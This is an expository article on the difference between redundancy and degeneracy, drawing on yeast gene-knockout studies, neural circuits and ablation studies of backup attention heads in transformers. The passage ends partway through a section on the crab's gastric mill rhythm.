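# Degeneracy and redundancy as relations between structure and function, in biology and in trained transformers

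## Two ways for a system to survive the loss of a part

Redundancy and degeneracy are two relations between the parts of a system and what those parts do. A redundant system has duplicates of a part, so a spare can replace one that fails. A degenerate system has parts that differ in structure but can produce the same result, so one can fill in for another. Both arrangements keep a system working after damage, and seeing that it still works is not enough to tell which one is responsible. The distinction comes from biology, where Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that biologists had been using the word "redundancy" for both. It is now also relevant to artificial neural networks, because some language models still give the right answer after researchers disable the components that normally produce it.

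The flight computers of the Space Shuttle had both kinds of protection. Four of them ran the same software in tight synchrony, so if one broke down, three others were still doing the same work. But all four would contain any mistake in the program. According to Chevers's *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, a review panel concluded that going without a further backup was an unnecessary risk. The backup, as the NASA Office of Logic Design describes it, was a fifth computer with independently written software that could continue the ascent or bring the vehicle home. Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* reports that a different company wrote that software because a "generic failure" might otherwise leave the crew without control of the vehicle.

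The four computers were redundant with one another, while the fifth did the same job by other means. (It was also a general-purpose computer like the rest, so anyone comparing hardware would count five copies, and anyone comparing programs would count four copies and one different part. The level of detail at which one tells elements apart and compares them, their grain, can change the verdict.)

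### The two definitions

In *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001), Edelman and Gally define redundancy as identical elements performing the same function, and degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements "to perform the same function or yield the same output". They add that degenerate elements "may yield the same or different functions depending on the context", which matters more in practice than either definition. Identical elements cannot do that, because two copies in the same situation, with the same inputs, do the same thing.

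*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system, illustrates the contrast by comparing a twin-engine boat with a boat that has sails and oars. In a steady wind, either sails or oars can move the boat, and someone who saw only its position on a chart could not tell which the crew was using. When the wind drops, only the oars still work. In the twin-engine boat, a tank of bad fuel stops both engines. *Degeneracy* (2009), a paper on robustness and evolution in biological systems, similarly argues that copies of a part can replace one that breaks, or raise output when demand rises, but protect only against this "more of the same" type of variation.

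Systems that differ in structure need not differ in behaviour. Two sorting programs, for example, can go through different steps and still return the same list for every input. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a theoretical paper on the control of movement, Paclet and Duprat (2026) hold that non-identical elements "necessarily diverge in some context". That is stronger than Edelman and Gally's "may", and too strong as a matter of logic. Paclet and Duprat later acknowledge that the claim rests on a biological inference, which observations of living circuits support. For example, two circuits in a crab's stomach produce comparable rhythms at rest but diverge when exposed to a hormone.

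It is safer to use behavior only to rule out that two elements are copies, which it does when they behave differently in the same situation. If they have behaved alike so far, they may be copies, or they may differ in a situation where nobody has yet observed them.

Whether the sorting programs do the same thing also depends on what one observes. They produce the same list, but one may take a thousand times longer than the other, so they differ if running time counts. Applying either definition therefore requires first specifying three terms. An *element* is a part of a system at a chosen level of description, such as a gene, a neuron or a component of a language model. The *output* is the variable used to judge whether two elements do the same thing. The *context* is the conditions under which one observes that output, including any damage to other elements.

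Paclet and Duprat treat degeneracy as a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation, which is any change of conditions the experimenter applies. In their example, two settings of a spinal circuit bend the elbow by 43 and 47 degrees. The settings are equivalent if the output is the rough amplitude of the movement, but not if it is the timing of the nerve cells' firing. On this account, degeneracy is relative but real, like solubility, which a substance has only relative to a solvent.

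Degeneracy also has two technical meanings unrelated to the one used here. In quantum mechanics, an energy level is degenerate when several distinct states share that energy. In research on neural-network training, such as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) and *Dead Directions* (2026), degeneracy means that some changes to a network's parameters leave its loss (the error that training reduces) unchanged.

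### Taking a part away

The usual way to learn what an element contributes is to remove it and compare the output before and after. Geneticists call this a knockout when they disable a gene, neuroscientists call damage to a brain region a lesion, and machine-learning researchers use the term ablation. The terms have begun to mix. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call their removals "knockouts" in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of a small language model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes "lesions" that set to zero the top 1% of the weights in one of a model's matrices, ranked by estimated importance.

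A removal that ruins the output is fairly easy to interpret, but one that changes nothing is harder because at least three explanations fit. The element may have contributed nothing to this output, a copy may have compensated for its loss, or a structurally different element may have done so.

Removing elements in combination can show whether one compensates for the loss of another. Suppose that losing either A or B alone does little, but losing both ruins the output. Then neither was irrelevant, and at least one could compensate for the loss of the other. The experiment doesn't show whether A and B are copies, like a ship's two engines, or different parts that can do the same job, like sails and oars in a wind. To find out, a researcher has to examine how A and B work or find a context in which their effects differ.

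### Uncertainty in bits

Ablation shows whether an element matters. Edelman and his colleagues used information theory, whose basic quantity is entropy, to measure how strongly an element's state is related to an output and how much two elements overlap in that respect.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the state of a variable. The unit is the bit, and *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains it through elimination: an observation that rules out half of the probability yields exactly one bit. A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone looks at it. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) extends the example in both directions: three flips of a fair coin give 3 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides gives none, since there was nothing to find out. In general, if a variable X takes the value x with probability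 p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The formula gives about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. That is less than for the fair coin, because a person who always guesses "heads" will usually be right.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Paclet and Duprat write it, for a set of elements X and an output O, in two equivalent ways:

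MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O) = H(O) − H(O | X).

Here H(X, O) is the uncertainty about X and O together, and H(O | X) is the uncertainty about O that remains once X is known.

For example, X could be a fair coin flip and O a colleague's report of it. If the colleague always reports correctly, H(X) and H(O) are each 1 bit, and their joint entropy is also 1 bit because the flip determines the report. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the colleague instead reports the flip of another fair coin, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. If the colleague is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip remain after the report, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

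If a second colleague also reports the flip and is always right, each report carries 1 bit about it. Those add up to 2 bits, but the two reports together carry only 1. The excess is a sign of overlap. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman based their 1999 measures of redundancy and degeneracy on comparisons like this, between what elements carry separately and what they carry in groups. The calculation does not depend on how the colleagues learned the result, so it would be the same if one had watched the coin and the other had heard it land.

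Another limit of mutual information, which Paclet and Duprat stress, is that it is symmetric. The flip and the report each carry 1 bit about the other, although only the flip causes the report. Two variables can also share information because a third drives both. Finding the direction of influence requires an intervention. Turning the coin over changes the report, but falsifying the report doesn't change the coin. The 1999 measures therefore combine mutual information with an intervention, the injection of noise into chosen elements.

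### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the transformer's structure in a way that is useful for studying what happens when a part is lost.

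The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two stages. The first stage consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and writes the result there. One pair of matrices in the head determines where the information comes from, and another pair determines what the head writes. The second stage, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

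Heads within a layer run in parallel. Each adds its output to the *residual stream*, the vector that runs through all the layers at each position. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as "simply the sum" of the earlier layers' outputs and the original token vector. Ablating a head therefore changes one term in that sum. The other heads in the same layer don't read that head's output, so only later components can change in response. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

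Layer normalisation complicates ablation. Before a layer reads the stream, and again at the end, this step brings the vector to a standard scale, roughly by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of most of their mathematics because neighbouring weights can absorb it, except for a variable scaling factor. That factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one head's contribution can enlarge or shrink the contributions of the others, even if those heads write the same output as before.

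After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. To find out whether a model prefers one answer to another, researchers therefore measure the *logit difference* between the two.

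Wang and colleagues used it on a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and it ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was 49%, since other words could follow too.

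Ablating a head means replacing its output, and the simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. For example, a head might write 6 in some direction when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John. Setting its output to zero removes the information about the name, but it also removes the average of 5, which doesn't depend on the name.

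Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This erases what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what is erased. In every ordinary IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved a head's signal that *some* name is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, using the same sentence template to keep the grammar fixed.

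A third method, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice between these methods can materially affect the result. Because every ablation puts something in place of what it removes, a claim that a network survived one should name the replacement.

### Backup heads and the word "degeneracy"

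Wang and colleagues identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. When they knocked these out, other heads began to do the copying. Heads that do a job in the intact model are the *primary* heads for that job, and heads that do more of it once the primary heads are gone are *backup* heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a logit difference of 2.57 on its own set of prompts, and removing all three primary heads changed it by only 0.28.

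Some researchers have already applied Edelman and Gally's term, degeneracy, to language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that suffice for a task, from five language models. Circuits for the same task differed in structure but worked in one another's place. The researchers call these circuits "functionally interchangeable" and describe the result as a form of degeneracy analogous to the biological one. Paclet and Duprat, however, treat interchangeability as the mark of redundancy and require degenerate elements to behave differently in some context. A structural difference and a shared output satisfy Edelman and Gally's definition, but it is less clear whether they are enough to distinguish a different part from a slightly altered copy.

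It remains open whether a transformer's backup heads are spare copies of the primary heads or different parts that produce the same output when the primary heads are missing. It is also open whether anyone can compute the 1999 measures for a trained transformer, which would allow a numerical answer to the first question instead of one that depends on the choice of terms.

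## Edelman and Gally's case that living systems are degenerate

By the late 1990s geneticists could delete a chosen gene from a mouse or a yeast cell, and the deletion often had little effect. Edelman and Gally start from this puzzle. They report that up to 30% of gene knockouts have little or no visible effect, and that fewer than half of more than 500 deletions in yeast slowed the cells' growth. The puzzle has grown since. *Backup without redundancy* (Ihmels, Collins and colleagues, 2007) reports that fewer than 20% of yeast genes are essential, and that most of the other deletions have little or no detectable effect in rich medium, the nutrient-rich broth in which laboratories usually grow yeast.

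Many gene knockouts have no visible effect. Edelman and Gally propose that a network of different genes compensates for the missing one, and they reject the explanation that the deleted genes were useless. Some steps in their argument are better supported than others. Useless genes should be rare, because selection does not protect them from disabling mutations. This is the standard reason, and the argument needs it or something like it. So other genes must be compensating for the loss. Examples from every level of biology suggest that the compensating element usually differs in structure from the lost one. Edelman and Gally argue that such a widespread pattern needs a general cause, which they find in natural selection.

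### Useless, compensated for, or not needed at the moment

A useful gene can be deleted without visible effect even when nothing compensates for its loss. Harrison, Papp and colleagues (2007), in *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast*, point out that the impact of a deletion may depend on the environment, on compensation, or on both. For example, a yeast cell that takes up an amino acid from its growth medium can do without the genes for making it. Nothing has compensated for their loss, and the cell will stop growing in a medium without that amino acid.

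Researchers who tested more conditions found more effects. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes screens by Hillenmeyer and colleagues in which 97% of yeast genes were necessary for optimal growth in at least one condition. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, combined 14,495 published screens and found that virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one.

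That last result is weaker than it sounds. A strong effect meant a score more than three standard deviations from the most typical mutant's. If the scores followed a bell curve, noise alone would produce a strong effect in about 0.27% of screens, and the median gene had one in only 0.6%. There is little doubt about some genes, though, such as those for making the amino acid tryptophan. They had strong effects in an average of 12.5% of screens, and mutants without them were sensitive to more than a thousand chemical compounds.

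Edelman and Gally were therefore probably right that few of these genes are useless, but some of the silent knockouts can be explained without compensation. Deleting genes in pairs helps to distinguish the cases. Ihmels and colleagues found that 80–90% of the genes in their data had at least one partner whose loss made their own deletion much more harmful. Only 30–40% had shown a growth defect when deleted singly and tested in five environments. Two of the genes, *hac1* and *ire1*, switch on the cell's response to misfolded proteins. Deleting either slows growth only if the cell also loses genes that help proteins to fold.

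### Four cases of different structures with one output

Edelman and Gally support the next step in their argument with a long list of cases, from molecules to communication between animals. The genetic code is the most familiar. Cells read genes in triplets of chemical letters called codons. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 each specify one of 20 amino acids, and six of those specify leucine. Synonymous codons differ in their letters but share an output, the amino acid that the cell adds to the protein, so a mutation from one leucine codon to another leaves the protein's sequence unchanged.

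Antibodies that bind the same antigen (a molecule that the immune system recognises, such as part of a virus) can differ in their sequences and in the shape of their binding sites. If the virus mutates, some may still bind it while others do not. Immunologists also call a single receptor degenerate when it recognises many antigens, as *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* describes. This is the reverse of Edelman and Gally's sense, in which different structures perform the same function.

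In the fruit fly, fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick together, and the Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Although the two hardly resemble each other, an embryo missing either one still wires its nervous system properly, while losing both disrupts the paths of its nerve fibres.

The fourth case is movement. Different patterns of muscle contraction can produce the same output, moving a hand along a particular path. The patterns vary in which muscles pull and how hard. If opposing muscles both pull harder, the path may stay the same, but the arm is stiffer and will respond differently to a knock.

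All four cases fit the definition of degeneracy, but only the fly shows one element compensating for the loss of another. A leucine codon isn't in reserve in case a different leucine codon disappears. Muscle patterns are alternative ways of using the same muscles, so they may not survive the loss of a muscle. To explain a silent knockout, the alternative structure has to be present in the same organism and able to act when the gene is missing. The definition doesn't require that. (How different two structures must be is a separate difficulty, which the fly proteins avoid by being so unlike.)

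A list of favourable cases also doesn't show how often the compensating element is different rather than a copy, and finding that out requires counting both kinds of case.

### Duplicate genes or distributed robustness

Genomes contain many duplicate genes, called paralogues, and one may compensate if another is lost. Alternatively, many different parts may contribute to a function and together compensate for the loss of one. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner calls this distributed robustness. In 2000 he tested both explanations in yeast. If duplicates were mostly responsible for robustness, deleting a gene should do less harm when it has a very similar duplicate. Wagner concluded instead that interactions among unrelated genes were the major cause. In 2005 he more cautiously called distributed robustness "equally or more important" than gene redundancy.

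Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, had more data than Wagner, with measurements for nearly every single-gene deletion in yeast. They found that the more similar two duplicates were, the more often one compensated for the loss of the other, which is the relationship Wagner's test had looked for. They estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no effect.

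This was still a correlation, and genes that matter less might be more likely to end up with a duplicate. Ihmels and colleagues therefore tested for compensation directly by deleting both genes in a duplicate pair. In their sample, 59 of 90 duplicate genes (about two-thirds) could be deleted on their own with little or no effect, compared with 47% of 300 single-copy genes. That is about 17 more duplicates than the single-copy rate would predict. The same number, 17 of the 59 (29%), became severely harmful to delete once their partner was also missing.

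The 29% is a share of only those dispensable genes that have a duplicate. About 140 single-copy genes were just as dispensable. Across both groups, duplicates account for 17 of about 200 dispensable genes, or fewer than one in ten. The share therefore depends heavily on which genes are counted, and this one is not an estimate for the whole genome, because Ihmels and colleagues left out families of three or more related genes. Their own figure for the overall contribution of duplicates is about 25%.

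Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, used a formula. Let the fitness of the intact strain, judged by its growth, be 1, and let W_A, W_B and W_AB be the fitness of strains that lack gene A, gene B or both. If the two losses act independently, W_AB should equal W_A × W_B. For example, if each single deletion reduces fitness to 0.9, the double deletion should reduce it to 0.81. A measured value of 0.5 would mean that each gene had been covering for part of what the other does. Dean and colleagues measure the overlap as

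(W_A W_B − W_AB) / (1 − W_AB),

which in this example is 0.31/0.5, or 0.62. The value is 0 when the losses are independent and 1 when neither single deletion does any harm.

In 69 of 201 duplicate pairs (34%), deleting both genes did significantly more harm than expected if the two genes acted independently, and in 49 of those the double deletion was lethal. Among 90 pairs of unrelated genes, Dean and colleagues found no overlap beyond the expected false positives. Much of the effect came from genes for the ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins. Of the 36 ribosomal pairs, 30 overlapped, compared with only 39 of the other 165. They note a likely upward bias, because they excluded 32 pairs in which losing one gene was already lethal.

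Duplicates thus contribute to yeast's robustness, and *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* describes similar evidence from human cancer cells, which often survive the loss of either paralogue but not of both. Unrelated genes remain important too. The 90 unrelated pairs are weak evidence against that, since a gene has thousands of possible partners and any given pair will usually have no functional connection. Testing pairs may also miss backup among larger groups of genes. *Multiple knockout analysis of genetic robustness in the yeast metabolic network* (Meilijson, Kupiec and Ruppin, 2006) reports groups of up to eight genes that backed one another up in a simulation of yeast metabolism.

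### Why a duplicate need not be a copy

Duplicate genes start as copies and then change, so compensation by duplicates rather than networks can still be degeneracy. Dean and colleagues count two genes as redundant if they are partly interchangeable in their effect on growth, even if their biochemical functions are very different. Edelman and Gally would call such a pair degenerate. Duplicates could therefore account for a high share of compensation and still fit their view, as long as the duplicates that compensate have diverged.

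Most duplicate genes that can cover for each other have diverged in function. Ihmels and colleagues profiled each gene by the other deletions that made its loss more harmful. Perfect copies would have almost no such interactions except with each other. The duplicates that covered for each other in rich medium had as many interactions as ordinary genes, and their profiles usually resembled those of unrelated genes more than their partner's. They could compensate for each other in favorable conditions but not in general, which the paper's title calls "backup without redundancy."

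Two yeast enzymes, Sir2p and Hst1p, provide an even clearer case. They descend from the same gene but normally do different jobs. Hst1p helps keep certain genes for spore formation switched off. Hickman and Rusche (2007), in *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*, found that Sir2p contributes to this only when Hst1p is absent. Studying Sir2p only in healthy cells would therefore miss this function.

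This kind of compensation doesn't require detecting damage. *Active compensation for changes in TDH3 expression* distinguishes passive compensation, where the surviving gene's normal activity is enough, from active compensation, where its activity changes in response to the loss. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, for example, the gene *CLV1* normally represses three related genes, so they become more active when *CLV1* is deleted.

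In the yeast data, the genes closest to true copies are those for histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Ihmels and colleagues studied two pairs with identical coding sequences, and in each pair one gene could cover for the other in rich medium. Yet deleting one gene of a pair was still harmful in combination with many other deletions. This is likely because cells need so much histone that both genes are normally active, and losing one leaves a shortage. Two identical genes are fully redundant only if one alone can produce as much as the cell needs.

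### Planned redundancy and unplanned degeneracy

Edelman and Gally contrast evolved systems with engineered ones. Engineers plan redundancy by deciding which failures to guard against and adding spare parts accordingly, whereas nobody plans an organism. In *Degeneracy*, the computer scientist James Whitacre expands on this contrast. Planners usually give each component a single function and remove irrelevant interactions, so that cause and effect are easy to trace. The components of an organism have no assigned functions, and one component may contribute to several.

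This contrast between engineered and living systems is only a tendency. Engineers deliberately gave the Space Shuttle a fifth computer that differed from the other four, and Whitacre cites the pacemaker cells that generate a jellyfish's swimming rhythm as an example of biological redundancy.

Edelman and Gally go further and call degeneracy both a prerequisite for natural selection and an inescapable product of it. On the first claim, selection needs variation to act on, but if every change in structure changed what an organism could do, most changes would be harmful and selection would remove them. Degeneracy lets differences accumulate without immediate harm, and some may prove useful when conditions change. On the second claim, selection depends on how well organisms survive and reproduce, whichever structures make this possible, so structures that work equally well can all persist.

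Calling degeneracy a prerequisite for natural selection is too strong if the claim is about parts within an organism. Gene duplication is a major source of new genes, and it begins with two copies that are redundant in the strict sense. Selection can then act on later changes to them. Edelman and Gally could reply that the relevant variation is between individuals, whose different genomes yield equally fit bodies. That claim is more plausible, but it concerns harmless variation across a population and doesn't require any organism to contain a backup.

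The claim that degeneracy is an "inescapable product" of natural selection has more in its favour. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* explains why theory predicts that perfect redundancy is unstable. While two copies of a gene do exactly the same thing, the organism can lose either one without harm, and most duplicates do disappear. Those that persist usually have to diverge. Suppose a gene had three functions, and after duplication one copy lost the third function while the other lost the first. The organism now needs both genes, and both still perform the second function. They are a degenerate pair, although they were not selected to back each other up.

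This helps the theory, because selection for backup is usually too weak to preserve duplicates. A spare copy benefits only the rare individual whose other copy has broken. According to *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells*, selection for backup would be strong enough only if the mutation rate or the population were exceptionally large.

Overlap can last a very long time all the same. Many of the yeast pairs that Dean and colleagues studied go back to a duplication of the whole genome about 100 million years ago. In the worm *C. elegans*, Tischler, Lehner and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found duplicates that had kept redundant functions for more than 80 million years. But two-thirds of Dean's pairs had no detectable overlap in rich medium, and the histone genes show that identical coding sequences can persist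 when the cell needs a lot of the product. Selection often produces degeneracy, then, without being bound to. (Neural-network training also scores outputs and not the structures behind them, though whether it resembles selection in other ways is a separate question.)

### Whitacre's six links

Edelman and Gally's evolutionary claims left much to work out. In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre connects degeneracy with three properties: robustness, the persistence of a trait when conditions or genes change; evolvability, the capacity to produce new heritable traits that selection can act on; and complexity, here meaning that a system's parts are both specialised and integrated. He describes six links and the kind of evidence for each.

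| Link | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Degeneracy is a source of robustness | Gene deletions and other biological evidence; total contribution unknown |
| 2 | Degeneracy and complexity rise together | Simulated neural networks |
| 3 | Evolvability requires degeneracy | Abstract simulations of evolution |
| 4 | Complexity requires evolvability | The theory of natural selection |
| 5 | Complexity grows because it improves robustness | Theoretical arguments from biology and engineering |
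| 6 | Robustness leads to evolvability | Simulated gene networks and RNA molecules |

Links 2, 3 and 6 rest on simulation, and links 4 and 5 rest on theory. Only link 1 draws directly on experiments with organisms. Link 2 also depends on the 1999 measures and their definition of complexity.

Link 6 looks paradoxical because mutations change little in a robust organism. The proposed solution is a *neutral network*, a set of genomes that produce the same traits and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift through the network without harm, and mutations from different genomes in it can produce different new traits. Whitacre discusses a simulation of gene regulation in which such a network included genomes almost as different from one another as random ones. But in the population-genetics model that Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) used in *Mutational robustness can facilitate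 adaptation*, robustness could speed up adaptation or hold it back, depending on factors such as population size and mutation rate.

Whitacre answers (link 3) that the source of the robustness matters. He and Axel Bender simulated genomes whose proteins were either redundant or degenerate, keeping the total of their functions the same. Both kinds tolerated mutations, but the redundant systems had access to few new traits. Only the highly degenerate systems combined robustness with evolvability.

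Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, also suggest how degeneracy could make a whole system more robust than its individual backups would. Suppose four workers can each do two jobs. In a redundant team, two can do W or X and two can do Y or Z. In a degenerate team, the pairs are WX, XY, YZ and ZW. Both teams have two people who can do each job, and both can cope when each job needs one person. If W then needs nobody and Y needs two, the redundant team cannot cover the work, because Y and Z together need three people and only two can do either. The degenerate team can shift its spare capacity from W to Y, even though nobody can do both jobs, because the worker on W can move to X and free the XY worker to move to Y.

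In their simulations, degenerate systems were more robust than redundant ones, and the advantage grew with the size of the disturbance and of the system. This advantage depends partly on the model's assumption that there is little or no restriction on which functions a single protein can combine. In a real protein, a change that improves one function may damage another.

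## When two elements count as structurally different

In Whitacre and Bender's simulations, the programmers decided which proteins were copies and which were different, but real parts have no such labels. No two neurons have exactly the same shape and connections, and Paclet and Duprat note that even two settings of a simulated circuit differ numerically by construction. Whether two parts with the same output count as degenerate or redundant therefore depends on how closely they are compared. In enough detail, any two parts differ, so every such pair is degenerate and none is redundant, while a comparison that notes only that both are neurons makes every such pair redundant.

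The main conceptual objection to distinguishing degeneracy from redundancy is that whether two elements count as structurally different may depend on how closely someone looks. If it does, the classification may reflect the observer more than the system.

Whether two elements count as performing the same function also depends on how much difference in output is tolerated. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of neural models based on maps of real wiring, looked for small sets of neurons that could still perform a task. Removing neuron 1167 from the published circuit destroyed performance, with a degradation score of 0.912. Replacing it with neuron 86 lowered the score to 0.078. At a tolerance of 0.05, this substitute fails, and the published circuit is the only solution of its size that the search found. At a tolerance of 0.10, the substitute passes, as does another alternative with a score of 0.090,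 so the same network has at least three solutions.

Describing structure in finer detail turns redundancy into degeneracy, because elements that counted as the same now count as different. Under a stricter standard for what counts as the same output, elements whose outputs no longer match are neither redundant nor degenerate.

### Four inputs to one neuron

Paclet and Duprat illustrate the problem with an example from *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024). Four neurons send signals to a fifth. In one version, the four inputs are identical, and each is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire on its own. Albantakis and colleagues treat these inputs as redundant causes. In the other version, the connections have different weights, or strengths, and no input is strong enough alone. Only certain combinations make the neuron fire,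 and they call those combinations degenerate.

Suppose the neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 10. In the redundant version, each input contributes 12. In the degenerate version, the inputs contribute 7, 5, 4 and 3, so the neuron fires when it receives the 7 and any one of the others, or the 5, 4 and 3 together.

Paclet and Duprat object that the input neurons are the same in both versions. Only the weights have changed, so calling the second version degenerate depends on counting connection weights as part of the structure. Anyone who counted only the cell bodies would call it redundant too.

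The coarser description also has a problem. If only cell bodies count, the pair with weights 7 and 5 is identical to the pair with weights 5 and 4, yet only the first pair makes the neuron fire. A description is too coarse if two elements can both fit it and still affect the output differently in the same situation. Here the description must include the weights, but it can omit the colour of the cells.

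In this example, the redundant elements are single inputs and the degenerate ones are groups of inputs, so the level of description changes along with the weights.

Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds for a given context, because the effects may differ if the neuron's firing threshold changes. The table shows how the four combinations behave when the threshold rises to 12, and when it stays at 10 but the strongest input is lost.

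| Combination | Total | Threshold 10 | Threshold 12 | Threshold 10, without the 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 12 | fires | fires | silent |
| 7 + 4 | 11 | fires | silent | silent |
| 7 + 3 | 10 | fires | silent | silent |
| 5 + 4 + 3 | 12 | fires | fires | fires |

In the redundant version, by contrast, a threshold of 12 changes nothing, and a threshold of 13 stops every input from working.

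### Choosing a grain, or doing without one

One reply to the objection is that the grain depends on the question being asked. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* (Yang and Prescott, 2023), a review of how neurons keep their activity stable, uses dice as an analogy. Two dice can add up to 5 as 4 + 1 or as 2 + 3, and the review counts these as degenerate solutions, but it counts 4 + 1 and 1 + 4 as redundant. This makes sense if only the numbers matter. But if one die is red and the other white, and someone is about to take the red one away, then 4 + 1 and 1 + 4 count as different because they leave different numbers on the white die.

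Their other example is a building with two sources of electricity. Two power lines are redundant, whereas a power line and a generator are degenerate, because a hurricane could bring down both lines and leave the generator running. The type of source matters here because the threat is a hurricane. If the threat were a digger cutting through a cable, two lines on opposite sides of the building might count as different too.

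Once someone has named the threat, whether two lines share a weakness to it is a matter of fact, so the verdict isn't arbitrary. But people with different questions can reach opposite verdicts about the same building, and someone who chooses the question afterwards can choose one that gives the verdict they prefer. The reply works best if researchers state the grain before they see the result.

A more drastic reply is to compare effects instead of structures. Paclet and Duprat take this view, which they trace to the 1999 measures. They care how much two elements' effects on the output overlap, not whether the elements are identical, which avoids having to decide whether a connection's weight is part of a neuron.

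This removes one choice, but a researcher still has to decide what the elements are. They could be single neurons or whole pathways, and Paclet and Duprat acknowledge that redrawing the boundaries changes the measured value even when the circuit stays the same. Comparing only effects also has the odd result that parts count as redundant even when they produce the same effect by different means. For example, two programs that sort lists by different methods would count as redundant until someone found an input that exposed a bug in only one of them.

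That exception suggests a third reply, requiring degenerate elements to behave differently in some context. The four combinations of inputs all work at a threshold of 10, but two of them fail at 12. This test doesn't depend on whether a weight is part of a neuron. The choice of context matters, however. Raising the threshold will never separate 7 + 5 from 5 + 4 + 3, because both add up to 12. Removing the strongest input does separate them, because only 7 + 5 uses it.

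### A relation with three terms

Paclet and Duprat build this dependence on context into their three-term relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. Specifying the system includes specifying the grain at which it is described. They argue that nothing can be measured without a specified output and perturbation.

A simulated spinal circuit by Cattaert and colleagues (2026) illustrates how the output matters. Its 12 neurons and 30 synapses control two muscles that move an elbow. The circuit receives feedback from muscle spindles, which register a muscle's length and speed, and from tendon organs, which register tension. Without the tendon organs, the model still produces smooth movements, although they are slower and cover a smaller range. But it never produces the three-phase pattern of muscle activity that accompanies fast, large movements in the complete model. The tendon organs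 are therefore dispensable for smooth movement but necessary for the three-phase pattern. The overlap runs in one direction at most, because the model produces no valid movements without spindle feedback, so the tendon organs cannot compensate for the loss of the spindles.

A perturbation is defined partly by its duration. A motor unit is a motor neuron together with the muscle fibres it controls. Paclet and Duprat argue that two units able to produce the same force are interchangeable during a movement of a few hundred milliseconds, but may not be after weeks of training or immobilisation, which change the composition of the fibres. They conclude that the muscle is redundant on the short timescale and degenerate on the long one. This is less convincing than the spinal model because the units have changed in the meantime, as duplicate genes do after a duplication, and a difference that develops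 later doesn't show that they were different to begin with.

### Two ways to drive a crab's chewing rhythm

The crab *Cancer borealis* is a better test case. It has teeth in its stomach that alternately protract and retract to chew food, a movement called the gastric mill rhythm. Neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion produce this rhythm. The ganglion has only 26 neurons and can still produce rhythms after researchers isolate it from the rest of the nervous system.

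Experimenters can start the rhythm by stimulating a neuron called MCN1 or by bathing the ganglion in a peptide called CabPK, and the pattern is the same either way. Rodriguez's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network*, explains how the mechanisms differ. Both mechanisms work mainly through a neuron called LG, which fires during protraction and is silent during retraction.

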